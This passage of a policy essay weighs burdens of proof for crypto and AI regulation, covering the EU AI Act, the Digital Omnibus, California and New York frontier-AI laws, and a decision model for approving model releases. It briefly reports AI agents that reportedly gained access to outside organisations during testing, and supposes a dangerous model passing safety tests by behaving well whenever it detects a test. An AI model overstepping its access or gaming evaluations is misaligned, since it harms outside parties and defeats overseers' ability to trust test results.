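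SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, raised a similar concern in *Regarding Requests for Exemptive Relief from the Federal Securities Laws*. It warned that the risks in a sandbox "differ materially" from those in high-volume markets, and argued that exemptions should not replace ordinary rulemaking. Although some of its members would compete with the new platforms, the argument holds, because a small trial can reveal faulty software but not what happens when millions of people try to sell at once. CoinLab's *SEC's Atkins signals formal rules for tokenized securities* (2026) reports that Atkins now wants staff to start formal rulemaking in the coming months.

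The exemption has little to do with the original promises. Only verified users can trade on these platforms, and a family without a bank account gains little from a new way to trade American shares.

### Did people without bank accounts use it?

El Salvador is the best test because its government did so much to encourage people to use bitcoin. It required shops to accept bitcoin and released an app, Chivo Wallet, which held both bitcoin and dollars. Everyone who signed up got $30 in bitcoin and a discount on petrol.

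Alvarez, Argente and Van Patten (2023), in *Are cryptocurrencies currencies?*, combined a nationally representative, face-to-face survey of 1,800 households with blockchain records of Chivo transactions. A summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, *El Salvador's Experiment with Bitcoin as Legal Tender*, reports that very few households joined after the start of 2022. More than 60 per cent of the early downloaders made no further transactions after spending the bonus, and another 20 per cent hadn't spent it yet. The few very active users were mostly educated young men who already had bank accounts. The blockchain records, which cover a longer period, show that use was "low, concentrated, and has been decreasing", according to the paper's dataset description.

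The survey can't fully separate people's objections to bitcoin from their problems with the Chivo app. Chivo had technical faults, and thieves used other people's identities to claim bonuses, so a better app might have kept more users. But people named privacy as an important barrier, and many preferred cash, which a better app wouldn't have changed. Few products are promoted this heavily, so the result is good evidence against bitcoin as everyday money for people without bank accounts.

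In December 2024, El Salvador agreed to limit its bitcoin policy in exchange for a $1.4 billion loan from the International Monetary Fund. The next month, its legislature repealed part of the law, making acceptance of bitcoin voluntary and barring people from paying taxes with it.

American data support the promise slightly more. In the Federal Reserve's 2021 survey of household finances, 12 per cent of adults had held or used crypto in the past year, but only about 3 per cent had used it to buy something or send money. Of the people who had used it that way, 13 per cent had no bank account, about twice the share among all adults. So crypto payments did attract people outside the banking system, but those users were only about four in every thousand adults. Payments were no more common in the 2024 survey.

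### Who lost money?

Most people who bought crypto hoped to profit, but many lost money. In *Crypto shocks and retail losses* (2023), economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, studied downloads of more than 200 crypto trading apps in 95 countries. They couldn't see what each person bought, so they assumed that users bought $100 of bitcoin in the month they downloaded an app and every month afterwards. By December 2022, the median user would have put in $900 and lost $431. Nearly three-quarters of users had downloaded an app when bitcoin cost more than $20,000, above its price at the end of the study.

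The share of buyers who lost money depends heavily on the end date, and the BIS stopped counting when bitcoin was near its low. Bitcoin passed $120,000 in October 2025, so people who had bought in 2021 and held on made a profit. By early December 2026 it had fallen to about $52,800, according to CoinLab's price listing, and anyone who had bought near the peak had lost more than half. The BIS findings about timing depend less on the end date. People mostly joined after prices had risen, and the BIS economists found signs that large holders sold to small ones during the crashes of 2022.

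Traders' gains and losses are a poor measure of crypto's benefit to society. A trader's profit on bitcoin usually comes from what a later buyer pays, whereas a cheaper remittance saves one family money without costing another family anything.

### Stablecoin remittances

Remittances are the best case for crypto's promised benefits. The World Bank found that sending $200 abroad cost an average of about 6.5 per cent, or $13, in early 2025. The United Nations wants to cut this to 3 per cent by 2030. Moving a stablecoin between two digital wallets can cost a few cents and take seconds. Because the coin's price barely moves, the recipient isn't exposed to price swings like bitcoin's.

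People do seem to use stablecoins for remittances. In *DeFiying gravity?* (2025), another BIS study, Auer, Lewrick and Paulick estimated crypto flows between countries and found that more stablecoins moved where traditional remittances were expensive. This would make sense if migrants were trying to save on fees, although the researchers could only estimate where users were and didn't know why they sent the money. The BIS has been sceptical of crypto, so it had little reason to exaggerate. The Mexican exchange Bitso says it handled $6.5 billion of remittances from the United States to Mexico in 2024, about a tenth of the total. The figure is the company's own, but it covers money already sent and is not a forecast.

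Stablecoins save less on remittances than the fee for moving the coin suggests. The sender has to turn dollars into stablecoins, and somebody has to turn them into pesos at the other end. Both steps cost money, especially if the family wants cash. The saving should also be measured against the cheapest alternative, and ordinary digital services already charge less than the average that includes cash transfers. Often the sender never sees a token because a remittance company uses stablecoins internally, and those customers benefit only if the company passes on its savings.

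In El Salvador, by contrast, less than 2 per cent of remittances arrived through digital wallets in early 2022, according to its central bank. A regulator who treated "crypto" as one product would have missed the difference between these cases. Stablecoin remittances have a real benefit, but it does very little to justify a speculative token or a looser rule for exchanges.

### Should someone approve financial products first?

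Eric Posner and Glen Weyl proposed a much stricter default in *An FDA for Financial Innovation* (2013). A government agency would have to approve new financial products before anyone could sell them, as the Food and Drug Administration must approve medicines. The agency would judge whether people would use a product mainly for insurance or for gambling. A farmer who fixes the price of next year's wheat is insuring against a bad market, while two outsiders who bet on that price only add to their own risk. The agency would count insurance in a product's favour and ban products used mainly for gambling.

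The idea has a precedent in American futures regulation. From the 1970s, an exchange that wanted to offer a new futures contract had to show the CFTC that the contract served an economic purpose. Congress ended this requirement in 2000 and let exchanges certify for themselves that a contract complied with the law. Two Chicago exchanges used that procedure to launch bitcoin futures in December 2017, close to the top of a bubble. They would probably have struggled to pass Posner and Weyl's test, which would have required them to show that enough people needed to insure against changes in the price of bitcoin.

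The main objection is that nobody can foresee how people will use a product. Dollar stablecoins began in 2014 largely as a place for crypto traders to keep money between bets. An agency reviewing them that year would have seen a gambling tool and might well have rejected them. Their use for remittances, and for savings in countries with high inflation, became important only later. The opposite error is also possible, because speculators can take over a product that an agency approved as insurance.

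This objection is strong against a permanent refusal but weaker against provisional approval. An agency could allow a product on a small scale, collect data on who uses it and for what, and decide again after a few years. The EU's pilot regime and the SEC's exemption both work roughly like this, though neither requires companies to show that customers are better off. Adding that requirement at the end of the trial would make sense, because the company would have evidence by then.

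### Losses that money can repair

Posner and Weyl's comparison with medicines is also weak because a court can order a company to repay lost savings but can't undo a death. If an investor can prove the loss and find someone able to pay, compensation removes most of the harm. That makes a false negative less harmful in finance than in medicine, and trial and error a more reasonable way to learn. A legislature can then allow a small token offering with honest disclosure and leave buyers to sue. It should require much more evidence in advance when the harm is permanent, as it was for people poisoned by leaded petrol.

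However, compensation often depends on rules that exist before the harm. When the exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, about $8 billion of customers' money was missing. Customers of its Japanese branch could withdraw their assets within about three months, because Japanese law had required the branch to keep them separate from its own. Most other customers waited more than two years. The bankruptcy managers eventually paid them more than their accounts had been worth on the day of the collapse, but customers missed the gain from bitcoin, which had risen several times over by then. Holders of the stablecoin TerraUSD and its sister token Luna did far worse. The tokens lost about $40 billion in value in May 2022, and their bankrupt issuer could repay only a small fraction.

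Some financial harms also spread to people who never bought the product. In March 2023 Circle, the issuer of the stablecoin USDC, revealed that $3.3 billion of its reserves were stuck in the failed Silicon Valley Bank. The coin fell below 90 cents and recovered only after the US government guaranteed the bank's deposits. If a much larger stablecoin issuer had to sell its government bonds quickly, it could disrupt markets that ordinary banks and companies rely on, and nobody could work out who owed what to whom. The issuer's size and access to customers' money are therefore better reasons for requiring authorisation than the novelty of the technology. MiCA broadly follows this approach by requiring authorisation for stablecoin issuers and exchanges but not for ordinary tokens. The GENIUS Act does too, except that a large issuer could get a licence by default if a regulator missed a deadline.

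## How have promised benefits shaped AI law in the EU and the US?

No EU or US statute requires permission to release a general-purpose AI model, however capable, although a company does need authorisation to run a crypto exchange in the EU. Legislators have argued instead about lesser duties, such as testing a model, publishing the results or helping an injured person find out what went wrong. Opponents usually reply that such rules would deprive Europe or America of the benefits of AI. Since 2024 that argument has helped to delay, weaken or defeat several of these duties, although the people making it have rarely shown how much benefit a particular rule would prevent.

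### What the AI Act asks of companies

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) came into force in August 2024 and sorts AI mainly by use. It bans a few uses and classes others as high-risk, including software that screens job applicants, marks exams, assesses whether someone can repay a loan, or acts as a safety component in a regulated product such as a lift. The European Commission expected high-risk systems to make up at most 10 per cent of AI applications.

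| Kind of AI | What the law requires | Who must persuade |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses, such as social scoring | Nobody may sell or use the system for this | The authority, that the ban covers the system |
| High-risk systems | The developer tests and documents the system, then declares that it complies | Usually the authority, after sale, that it does not |
| General-purpose models | The developer documents the model; for the largest models, it must also assess and reduce serious risks | The EU's AI Office, that the developer broke the rules |
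| Most other AI | Little or nothing, apart from telling people in some cases that they are dealing with AI | Whoever complains |

Developers of high-risk systems have to supply a lot of evidence, but most of them assess it themselves. This resembles registration under REACH, where a company submits data but no authority has to approve it before the product is sold. Outside assessors check some biometric systems and products such as medical devices that already needed an independent assessment. A developer can also decide that its system isn't high-risk, even in a listed area such as recruitment, if the system performs only a narrow task. The developer must write down its reasons, and an authority can challenge them.

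The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots. Legislators added them after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties for such models and proposed codes of conduct instead. They argued that Europe needed innovation-friendly rules to compete. Two young companies, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied for a lighter approach. The final law made the duties binding, but the three governments probably helped to keep them modest.

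The final law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer can try to rebut this, but the burden of proof is on the developer. Unless it succeeds, it must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents, but it can still release the model. A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply.

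These duties have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules. Uuk said that about three weeks after 2 August the Commission asked several developers, reportedly including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, to explain their safety practices.

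### The promise behind the Act, and what it would cost

The Commission also promised benefits in 2021, predicting that common rules would increase the use of AI by making people trust it more and letting companies sell the same product across the EU. According to Renda and colleagues, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board objected that the impact assessment did not show that European innovators could bear the costs and still compete, or that small companies would not be crowded out. The assessment included help for small companies, such as lower fees and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, but didn't estimate how many would benefit or whether the help would offset their costs.

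Andrea Renda, a co-author of the 2026 study, was also the lead author of the external study behind the Commission's assessment, as a footnote discloses. This made him well placed to judge the Act, but perhaps too close to it. He and his colleagues reach a mixed verdict. They praise the Act's focus on risky uses and its lists of those uses, which officials can update without a new law. They criticise the lack of foresight, which is partly a criticism of the preparatory work Renda led. They also find the Act too detailed to be a set of flexible principles and too vague for a hospital or a bank to know exactly what to do. The few sandboxes so far, such as Spain's, have not reassured them.

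The European Commission planned to monitor compliance, safety and how the market works under the AI Act, but not innovation. Officials will therefore collect little evidence on whether the Act increased the use of AI, as the Commission promised, or reduced it, as critics warned.

Critics of the AI Act estimated much higher costs than the Commission did. In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, part of the think tank ITIF, estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20 per cent. A small company with a turnover of €10 million might pay up to €400,000 to put one high-risk system on the market. The Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000–7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and checking compliance another €3,000–7,500, for a total of between 5 and 9 per cent of the system's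 value.

Both sides took their numbers from Renda's study. It estimated that a company would pay €193,000–330,000 to set up a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The Center for Data Innovation added the highest setup cost to the yearly maintenance cost. The Commission assumed that most companies already had such procedures and left their cost out of its estimate for each system.

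Renda and two colleagues replied in September 2021 that the critics had misread the study. Its estimate of 17 per cent extra cost applied only to high-risk systems, and only to companies that did none of the required work already. If high-risk systems make up a tenth of the market, applying the estimate only to them removes most of the €31 billion. The €400,000 figure is harder to dismiss because, although it is a worst case, a start-up with no quality procedures could face a bill of about that size for its first product. The Commission's average does not show how high the costs could be for such companies.

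Nobody can yet check either estimate against real bills, because the rules for high-risk systems still don't apply.

### The liability law that disappeared

The AI Act does little for people whom an AI system has already harmed. In September 2022 the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive to help them sue. Under most national laws, claimants must prove that the defendant was at fault and that the fault caused their loss. A job applicant wrongly rejected by a recruitment program can rarely prove this, because the company holds the records and even its engineers may not know why the program rejected the applicant.

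The directive would have changed this in two ways. A court could have ordered the company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system, and presumed a breach of duty if the company refused. If a claimant proved a relevant breach, the court could also have presumed that the breach led to the program's output, unless the company showed otherwise. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the loss.

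People cited innovation both for and against AI liability rules. The European Commission expected clearer rules to make the EU's AI market €500 million to €1.1 billion larger by 2025, because companies would know what they could be liable for and customers would trust the products. But it declined to reverse the burden of proof entirely because it thought this might hamper innovation. Industry groups thought even the Commission's milder proposal was unnecessary.

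In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, as part of a work programme devoted to simpler rules and competitiveness. Its official reason was that it saw no prospect of agreement between the Parliament and national governments. Axel Voss, the conservative member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, objected that the withdrawal would help only the largest technology companies. The Commission published no evidence that its earlier forecast of a larger market had been wrong.

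The revised Product Liability Directive, which governments must apply from 9 December 2026, covers part of the gap. It treats software as a product and lets a court presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. However, the directive covers only injuries, damaged property and lost data, so it won't help the rejected job applicant. It also protects only individuals, and only against products already on the market.

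Those limits matter for some recent incidents. Jahangir reports that the Commission is looking into cases in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly gained access to outside organisations during testing. The victims of such incidents are mostly companies, and the product may not yet be on sale. Voss and other members of the European Parliament have called for new liability rules, but Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner for technology, says the AI Act is sufficient.

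### The Digital Omnibus

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European standards bodies were late in writing the technical standards developers would use to comply, and many governments had not appointed the authorities that would supervise them. In November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed to postpone the duties until standards or other guidance existed.

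Industry wanted more than a postponement. The *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* from ERT, a club of large European companies, asked legislators whether they were offering an "administrative clean-up" or a real boost to competitiveness. It cited an estimate that complying with regulation of every kind may cost around €500 billion a year. Because the estimate is so broad, it is almost no guide to the cost of AI rules. It is more than a thousand times the €297–433 million that the Commission expected its changes to the AI Act to save.

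ITIF went further in its *Comments to the European Commission Regarding the European Innovation Act*, asking the EU to replace the precautionary principle with the innovation principle in digital law and to write the innovation principle into the treaties. It described precaution as regulating "even when there is no evidence of harm", an approach the judges in the *Pfizer* case had expressly ruled out. As evidence of decline, ITIF noted that the EU's share of world output in ten advanced industries fell from 22 per cent in 2000 to 16 per cent in 2022. The AI Act can't have contributed to that fall, since it only became law in 2024. ITIF also noted that venture capital investment averaged 0.2 per cent of GDP in the EU and 0.7 per cent in the United States, a difference that may explain more of the gap in AI than any safety rule does.

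Some of the pressure came from forecasts about AI itself. In May 2025, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in a speech that AI would approach human reasoning the following year. Seventy-three scientists asked her to withdraw the claim, which they traced to technology executives' marketing, and warned that such hype could lead to harmful policy changes (MLex, 2025). AI has since advanced so fast, especially in mathematics, that the forecast now looks more plausible than the scientists allowed. They were still right to ask for its source, and a correct forecast about capability would not show that safety duties hinder the benefits.

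The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment, saying that its amendments were technical and that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". It relied mainly on internal analysis and several consultations, one of which drew 513 responses. A staff paper set out the expected savings.

That explanation is hard to accept. Legislators could have chosen a shorter delay, for instance, or a delay only for small companies. The Parliament and the Council did in fact compare options and rejected several of the Commission's:

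| Subject | The Commission's proposal | The final law |
|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk duties | When standards or guidance are ready | Fixed dates |
| Systems whose developers decide they are not high-risk | No public registration | Registration, with less detail |
| Staff training in AI | Governments encourage it | Companies must still take supporting measures |
| AI that makes sexual images of people without consent | No new ban | A ban |

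The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, had criticised similar shortcuts. *Ombudsman finds maladministration in how Commission prepared urgent legislative proposals* describes procedural shortcomings she found in three other sets of proposals, on farm policy, migrant smuggling and companies' duties to check their supply chains. She pointed to an agreement in which the Commission promised to assess initiatives likely to have significant economic, environmental or social effects. She did not examine the Digital Omnibus, but a law meant to save companies hundreds of millions of euros would seem to qualify for such an assessment.

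According to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, the final version entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. Duties for systems used in areas such as employment and education now begin on 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. Those for AI inside regulated products begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the lack of standards and authorities as the reason. This is a better argument than competitiveness, because a company can't easily prove that it meets a requirement when nobody has agreed how to test for it.

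The delay will have effects long after 2027, though. Developers can keep selling copies of a system that is lawfully on the market before the new deadline without ever meeting the high-risk requirements, unless they significantly change its design. Each extra month allows more systems to qualify for this exemption. Exempt systems will be used to make judgments about people, which the Commission overlooked when it said that its proposal would not alter the Act's effect on fundamental rights because the requirements stayed the same. Under its own guidelines on precaution, the Commission was supposed to count any harm to these people too, but it put a figure only on the savings.

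The law also narrows the definition of a safety component to one that the developer intends to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A program meant to make a machine more efficient or convenient does not count. On the other hand, all small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified quality management system, which was previously open only to the very smallest. This directly addresses the €400,000 problem and seems to give up little protection.

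Legislators became stricter in one area. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), from 2 December 2026 the Act also prohibits AI that makes realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. A developer can break the law even if it never intended this use, because it must have reasonable and adequate safeguards wherever such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result. "Nudification" apps had already spread widely, and hardly anyone claimed they had benefits worth waiting for.

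The Commission's independent advisers have since urged more caution. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, published on 16 November 2026, the EU's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group recommended against compromising existing legislation. They called safety and security "absolute prerequisites" for developing and deploying AI. They accepted that lower-risk uses could advance faster, but wanted stronger testing and human oversight for uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse. They also wanted Europe to be able to evaluate AI independently of the companies that make it. Their advice is hard to reconcile with a law that had just postponed the duties specifically for high-risk systems. However, it is not binding, and it came four months after the vote.

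### California and New York

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, so states have been the first to legislate. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage. The bill would have barred release if the risk of such harm was unreasonable.

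Earlier drafts required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that their models would not pose such a risk. In August 2024 legislators changed this to a duty to take "reasonable care", the ordinary test in American negligence law. They also dropped a plan for a new state agency. The final version would still have required developers to produce evidence and hire outside auditors, but the state's attorney general would have had to prove a violation in court. Developers would not have needed approval, so the bill was much weaker than the rules for new medicines.

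OpenAI told Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that it would harm universities and developers who share their models openly. But Anthropic concluded after the amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He worried that it would give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He also thought it might protect people at the expense of "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good". His evidence about innovation was that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which shows how much the state could lose but not that the bill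 would have made any of them leave.

Newsom's objection to singling out large models would also support a broader law. Over the next year, a group of experts he had appointed, including Li, recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices. He then set that objection aside and signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations.

SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and follow what they publish. They must report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn of a catastrophic danger. The fine is at most $1 million for each violation. A developer that honestly describes weak safeguards can still release its model, so the law works much like MiCA's rules for ordinary tokens. California's developers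 have kept releasing new models under SB 53, which is mild evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but SB 1047 would have required more, and its effects were never tested.

New York went through the same process more quickly. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to bring it close to SB 53. She presented the result as a common benchmark for two leading technology states. The amended law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and, like SB 53, relies on disclosure.

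### From pre-emption to licensing

Technology companies and their allies in Washington have tried to stop the states from regulating AI at all. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz, the ban's main advocate in the Senate, compared it to the light regulation of the early internet and said a patchwork of state rules would help China win the race for AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to use federal broadband money as leverage. He said American companies must be free to innovate "without cumbersome regulation".

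The patchwork of state laws is a real burden, since a company may have to write much the same report in several ways. A single federal duty would remove that burden, but pre-emption without one would also remove the protection that the state laws provide. Supporters of pre-emption counted state bills, most of which never pass, instead of estimating how much innovation the existing laws had prevented.

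When Trump took office in January 2025, he revoked a Biden order that made developers of the largest models share their safety test results with the government. In June 2026, however, he issued an order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order says explicitly that it does not create a licensing requirement.

On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. In October, the national security law publication Lawfare called the result licensing in practice (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026).

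If that is right, the United States now has something like premarket approval for frontier AI, without the safeguards that make approval fair. Drug companies know what they must prove, to whom and to what standard, and they can challenge a refusal, but AI developers can't be sure of any of this. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials demanded strong evidence of danger in June, or whether they weighed what users lost while the models were unavailable.

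The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities, along with systems that show certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. The bill has not become law. Under such a ban, a developer could not gain an exemption by promising cures or economic growth. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in November that the precursor provision would make some of today's AI illegal. If so, the bill would take away products that people already use, and its sponsors would have to take that loss into account.

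The table sets out who promised what in each of these disputes, and what happened to the burdens.

| Measure | Promised benefit, and who invoked it | Evidence offered | What happened to the burdens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: high-risk systems | The Commission, for the rules: more trust and wider use | A cost study; little on competitiveness | Developers must supply evidence, but mostly judge it themselves |
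| AI Act: general-purpose models | France, Germany and Italy, against binding rules: European companies could compete | Argument, without an estimate | Developers of the largest models must assess risks; the AI Office must prove a breach |
| AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | The Commission, for it: a larger AI market. Later, against such rules: competitiveness | A forecast of €0.5–1.1 billion; none for the withdrawal | Claimants keep the burden of proving fault and causation |
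| Digital Omnibus | The Commission and industry: lower costs and more innovation | Consultations, internal analysis and a savings estimate | Developers' duties start 12–16 months later |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Newsom and OpenAI, against it: California's lead in AI | The number of leading companies in the state | No change; developers could still release models without an assessment |
| SB 53 | Newsom, for it: safety while the industry thrives | A report by experts | Large developers must disclose; the state must prove a violation |
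| RAISE Act | Hochul, for the amended version: one benchmark for two states | No estimate of effects on innovation | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Federal pre-emption | Trump and Cruz: victory over China, no patchwork | Counts of state bills | Would lift the states' duties from developers |
| June 2026 order | The administration, against formal licensing: American leadership in AI | Little that the public can see | Developers may need consent in practice, under an unknown standard |
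| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (pending) | None; its sponsors invoke danger | No claim about benefits to test | Would forbid the listed systems |

### Benefits that someone has measured

Some of AI's promised benefits have arrived, including better hurricane forecasts. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Google DeepMind's model now predicts storms three days ahead about as well as earlier models did two days ahead. The extra day helps people decide whether to evacuate. The meteorologist Michael Lowry found that, through early September 2026, the model had also beaten the center's official forecasts of storms' paths, by up to 30 per cent five days ahead. This is strong evidence because forecasts can be checked against a storm's actual path within days.

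In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, radiologists who used AI to read breast scans found 29 per cent more cancers than those who worked without it, and had 44 per cent fewer scans to read. The software already needed certification as a medical device, so this fairly strict rule didn't prevent the benefit.

The evidence on AI tutors is much more mixed. Three randomised trials reported results in 2026:

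| Trial | Result |
|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with Google's tutor (Google DeepMind) | Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress |
| 18 middle schools in Tennessee, Khan Academy with an AI tutor (Oreopoulos and Low) | Small gains, similar to those from Khan Academy without one |
| A US university, 30 instructors (Liu and colleagues) | Final grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations |

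Google was testing its own product in Sierra Leone, but a randomised trial is less prone to wishful thinking than a forecast. The trials' results probably differ more because of how people used the tutors than because of Google's involvement. Teachers led the sessions in Sierra Leone, whereas pupils in Tennessee seldom opened the tutor, and university students may have let it do work they needed to practise. Even in Sierra Leone, the stronger pupils gained most. A minister could therefore cite one of these trials as evidence that AI will improve education, but another would contradict that claim.

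These results do little to show that the disputed rules are too strict. Weather forecasting isn't on the AI Act's high-risk list, and SB 1047 would not have covered a specialised forecasting model that cost far less than $100 million to train. AI tutors are a better test, because the EU classes software as high-risk if it marks pupils' work and uses the results to steer their learning. Developers of such software were due to document its accuracy and risks from August 2026, but that deadline has moved to December 2027. Until then, schools will have to find out for themselves whether a tutor resembles the one in Sierra Leone or the one at the American university.

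## How should the costs of error set the burden of proof for frontier AI?

A government that decides whether a company may release a new frontier model can err by holding back a safe model (a false positive) or permitting a dangerous one (a false negative). If officials can estimate roughly how bad each error would be, they can work out how confident they need to be before permitting the model, and who should bear the burden of proof. For a model that might cause a catastrophe, this calculation usually puts the burden on the developer, even if the catastrophe is unlikely. The answer can change if nobody learns anything while the release is delayed, or if the delay gives rivals a large advantage.

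### The decision rule

Let *p* be the probability that the model will cause serious harm if the company releases it. Let *H* be the loss from releasing a dangerous model, and *D* the loss from holding back a safe one. If the government permits the model, the expected loss is *p* × *H*. If it refuses, the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *D*, because refusal is a mistake only if the model was safe. Permission is the better choice when the first number is smaller, which works out as:

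*p* < *D* / (*D* + *H*)

If *D* is 1 and *H* is 99, the government should permit the model only if *p* is below 1 per cent. This threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses. The threshold would be 10 per cent if a false negative were nine times as bad as a false positive, and 0.1 per cent if a false negative were 999 times as bad.

The threshold is a standard of proof. Who bears the burden depends on whether *p* is above or below it before anyone has tested the model. If *p* starts at 10 per cent, the government should refuse the model unless someone produces evidence of safety, so the burden falls on the developer. If *p* starts at 0.5 per cent, the government should permit the model unless someone produces evidence of danger. The same reasoning supports letting people sell a new spreadsheet program without prior approval.

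### What a test can prove

Suppose a safety test catches 90 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 20 per cent of safe ones. These error rates are invented, and real tests may be much less reliable. If *p* starts at 10 per cent, then 100 of every 1,000 models are dangerous and 900 are safe. Ten of the dangerous models and 720 of the safe ones pass the test, so a model that passes has a 10 in 730 chance of being dangerous, or about 1.4 per cent, which is just above the threshold. If the models that passed take a second, independent test with the same error rates, one dangerous model and 576 safe ones pass again, and *p* falls to about 0.2 per cent.

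The table shows the total loss from 1,000 such models under different policies.

| Policy | Dangerous models released | Safe models held back | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 100 | 0 | 9,900 |
| Release nothing | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| Release models that pass one test | 10 | 180 | 1,170 |
| Release models that pass two tests | 1 | 324 | 423 |
| Release models that pass three tests | 0.1 | 439 | 449 |

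A regulator can ask for too much evidence as well as too little. Relying on one test is worse than releasing nothing, even though the test catches most dangerous models. Requiring three passes is slightly worse than requiring two. A model that passed twice and then failed the third test would still have only a 0.8 per cent chance of being dangerous, so the government should release it anyway.

Evidence can also overcome the opposite default. If *p* starts at 0.5 per cent, one failed test raises it to about 2.2 per cent, which is enough to justify holding the model back.

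All this assumes that the tests err independently. If a dangerous model passes the first test by behaving well whenever it detects a test, it will probably pass the second in the same way. In the extreme case, the second test adds nothing and *p* stays at 1.4 per cent. To bring *p* below 1 per cent, the second test has to catch at least 42 per cent of the dangerous models that the first missed, assuming it flags safe models at the usual rate. Using two different methods, or two teams that don't share assumptions, is therefore more useful than running the same test twice.

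### Delay is not a ban

*D* is the cost of delay, because a government that refuses a model today can permit it later. Opponents of AI rules often count everything AI might ever do for the world as the cost of a rule, which greatly changes the result. Suppose a safe model would bring benefits worth 2 a year, so a six-month delay costs 1. If the government banned the model permanently, the lost benefits would be worth about 50 today at a discount rate of 4 per cent, and the threshold would rise from 1 per cent to about 34 per cent.

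But a temporary delay can become permanent. A 2 per cent chance of that happening here would add about 1 to *D* and double the threshold to 2 per cent. A fixed end date or a clear test for lifting the restriction makes that less likely.

The rule also assumes that officials know by the end of the delay whether the model is safe. If each six-month period has only a one-in-five chance of settling the question, they should expect to wait five periods. *D* is then 5, and the threshold is almost 5 per cent. If waiting would never reveal more about the model's safety or make it safer, a delay is effectively a ban.

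### The value of waiting

Economists studied this problem long before modern AI. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much people will value it. A society that preserves the area can develop it later, but it can't easily undo development. Arrow and Fisher showed that keeping the choice open has a value of its own, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

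The prospect of better information doesn't always justify more caution now. In a 2000 paper on the precautionary principle, Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich studied harms that build up over time, such as pollution. People who expect to learn more also expect to correct their course later, which makes some risk today more reasonable. Whether they should be more or less cautious overall depends on their attitude to risk.

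For AI, the threshold depends heavily on how the company releases the model. If the company runs the model on its own computers, it can switch the model off when something goes wrong. If that would avoid nine-tenths of the damage, *H* falls from 99 to 9.9 and the threshold rises to about 9 per cent. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can't recall the copies, and other people can often remove the safeguards cheaply. The same model could therefore deserve permission for one kind of release and not the other.

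### How fast should society adopt AI?

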